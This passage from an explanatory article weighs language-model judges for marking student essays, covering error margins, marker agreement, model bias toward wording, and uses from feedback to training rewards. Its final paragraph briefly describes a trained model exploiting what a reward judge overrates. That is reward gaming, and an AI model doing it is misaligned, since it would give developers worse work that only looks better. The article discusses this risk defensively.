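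The sample size limits what the check can detect. If the change in marks varies between essays with a standard deviation of 8, the margin of error for 40 essays is about 1.96 × 8 ÷ √40, or 2.5 marks. The judge's 2-mark drop could then be chance, but the 5-mark gain for polish probably isn't. With 12 essays the margin is about 4.5 marks, so a teacher working alone would detect only large faults.

Human marking takes the most time. Forty essays in four versions make 160 scripts, which take 40 hours to mark at 15 minutes each. A department or benchmark author could reasonably do this once and then re-mark a small subset with the judge after each model update.

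### The case for wider use, and the case against

Human marking is uneven. Corsi and colleagues cite older research on British psychology degrees in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The best single model's correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67, within that range. A model judge also gives an essay nearly the same mark each time, doesn't get tired and can return comments the same day. A school can measure any consistent bias in one model much more easily than the separate biases of 20 human markers.

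The same consistency can also count against model judges. A student who gets a harsh human marker on one essay will probably get a different marker next time, but a model that underrates a student's way of writing may do so every time. In the three-university study, features of the wording, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in human marks. Sentence complexity predicted only the AI marks. Length and vocabulary predicted both, and their link with human marks was stronger than OpRaise had reported. These are correlations, but they give students some reason to tailor their writing to the model. The researchers also note that such features vary with language background and schooling.

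The two cases carry different weight in different uses, because some errors are much easier to put right than others.

**Feedback on drafts** is the easiest use to justify, because a student can check a comment such as "you never rule out the plague" against the essay and ignore it if it's wrong. False reassurance is a greater danger than a wrong comment, so the feedback should consist of questions about the argument, with no mark.

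Using a model judge as **a second check on human marks** is also reasonable if a large disagreement only sends the essay to another person, and agreement isn't taken as proof that the mark is right. But the judges in the three-university study marked First-class essays about 12 marks too low on average, so a simple comparison would flag most of the best work. The school should instead flag gaps that are unusual for these models. If a marker gives an essay 75, a judge's mark of 63 is normal, but a 50 is a reason to look again.

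**Final grades** need a human marker who reads the essay. When human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. Newer models may be more accurate, but a school would need to show that on its own essays, and students would need a way to appeal to a person.

**Ranking models** is less affected by random errors, but a shared preference for one model's style can still distort the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that no judge was the most accurate on all four datasets. One of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed. Benchmark authors should therefore try both orders and report which version of the judge they used. They should also count each question once, however many judges vote on it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*,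 treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant result in 79% of simulated comparisons, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted once.

**Rewards for training** are the riskiest use of a model judge, because whatever the judge overrates can spread to every answer the trained model writes. A judge trained on expert ratings of arguments may be harder to fool, but developers should still have people regularly compare the model's new answers with its old ones without seeing the judge's scores. Developers should stop training if the scores rise while the arguments get worse.
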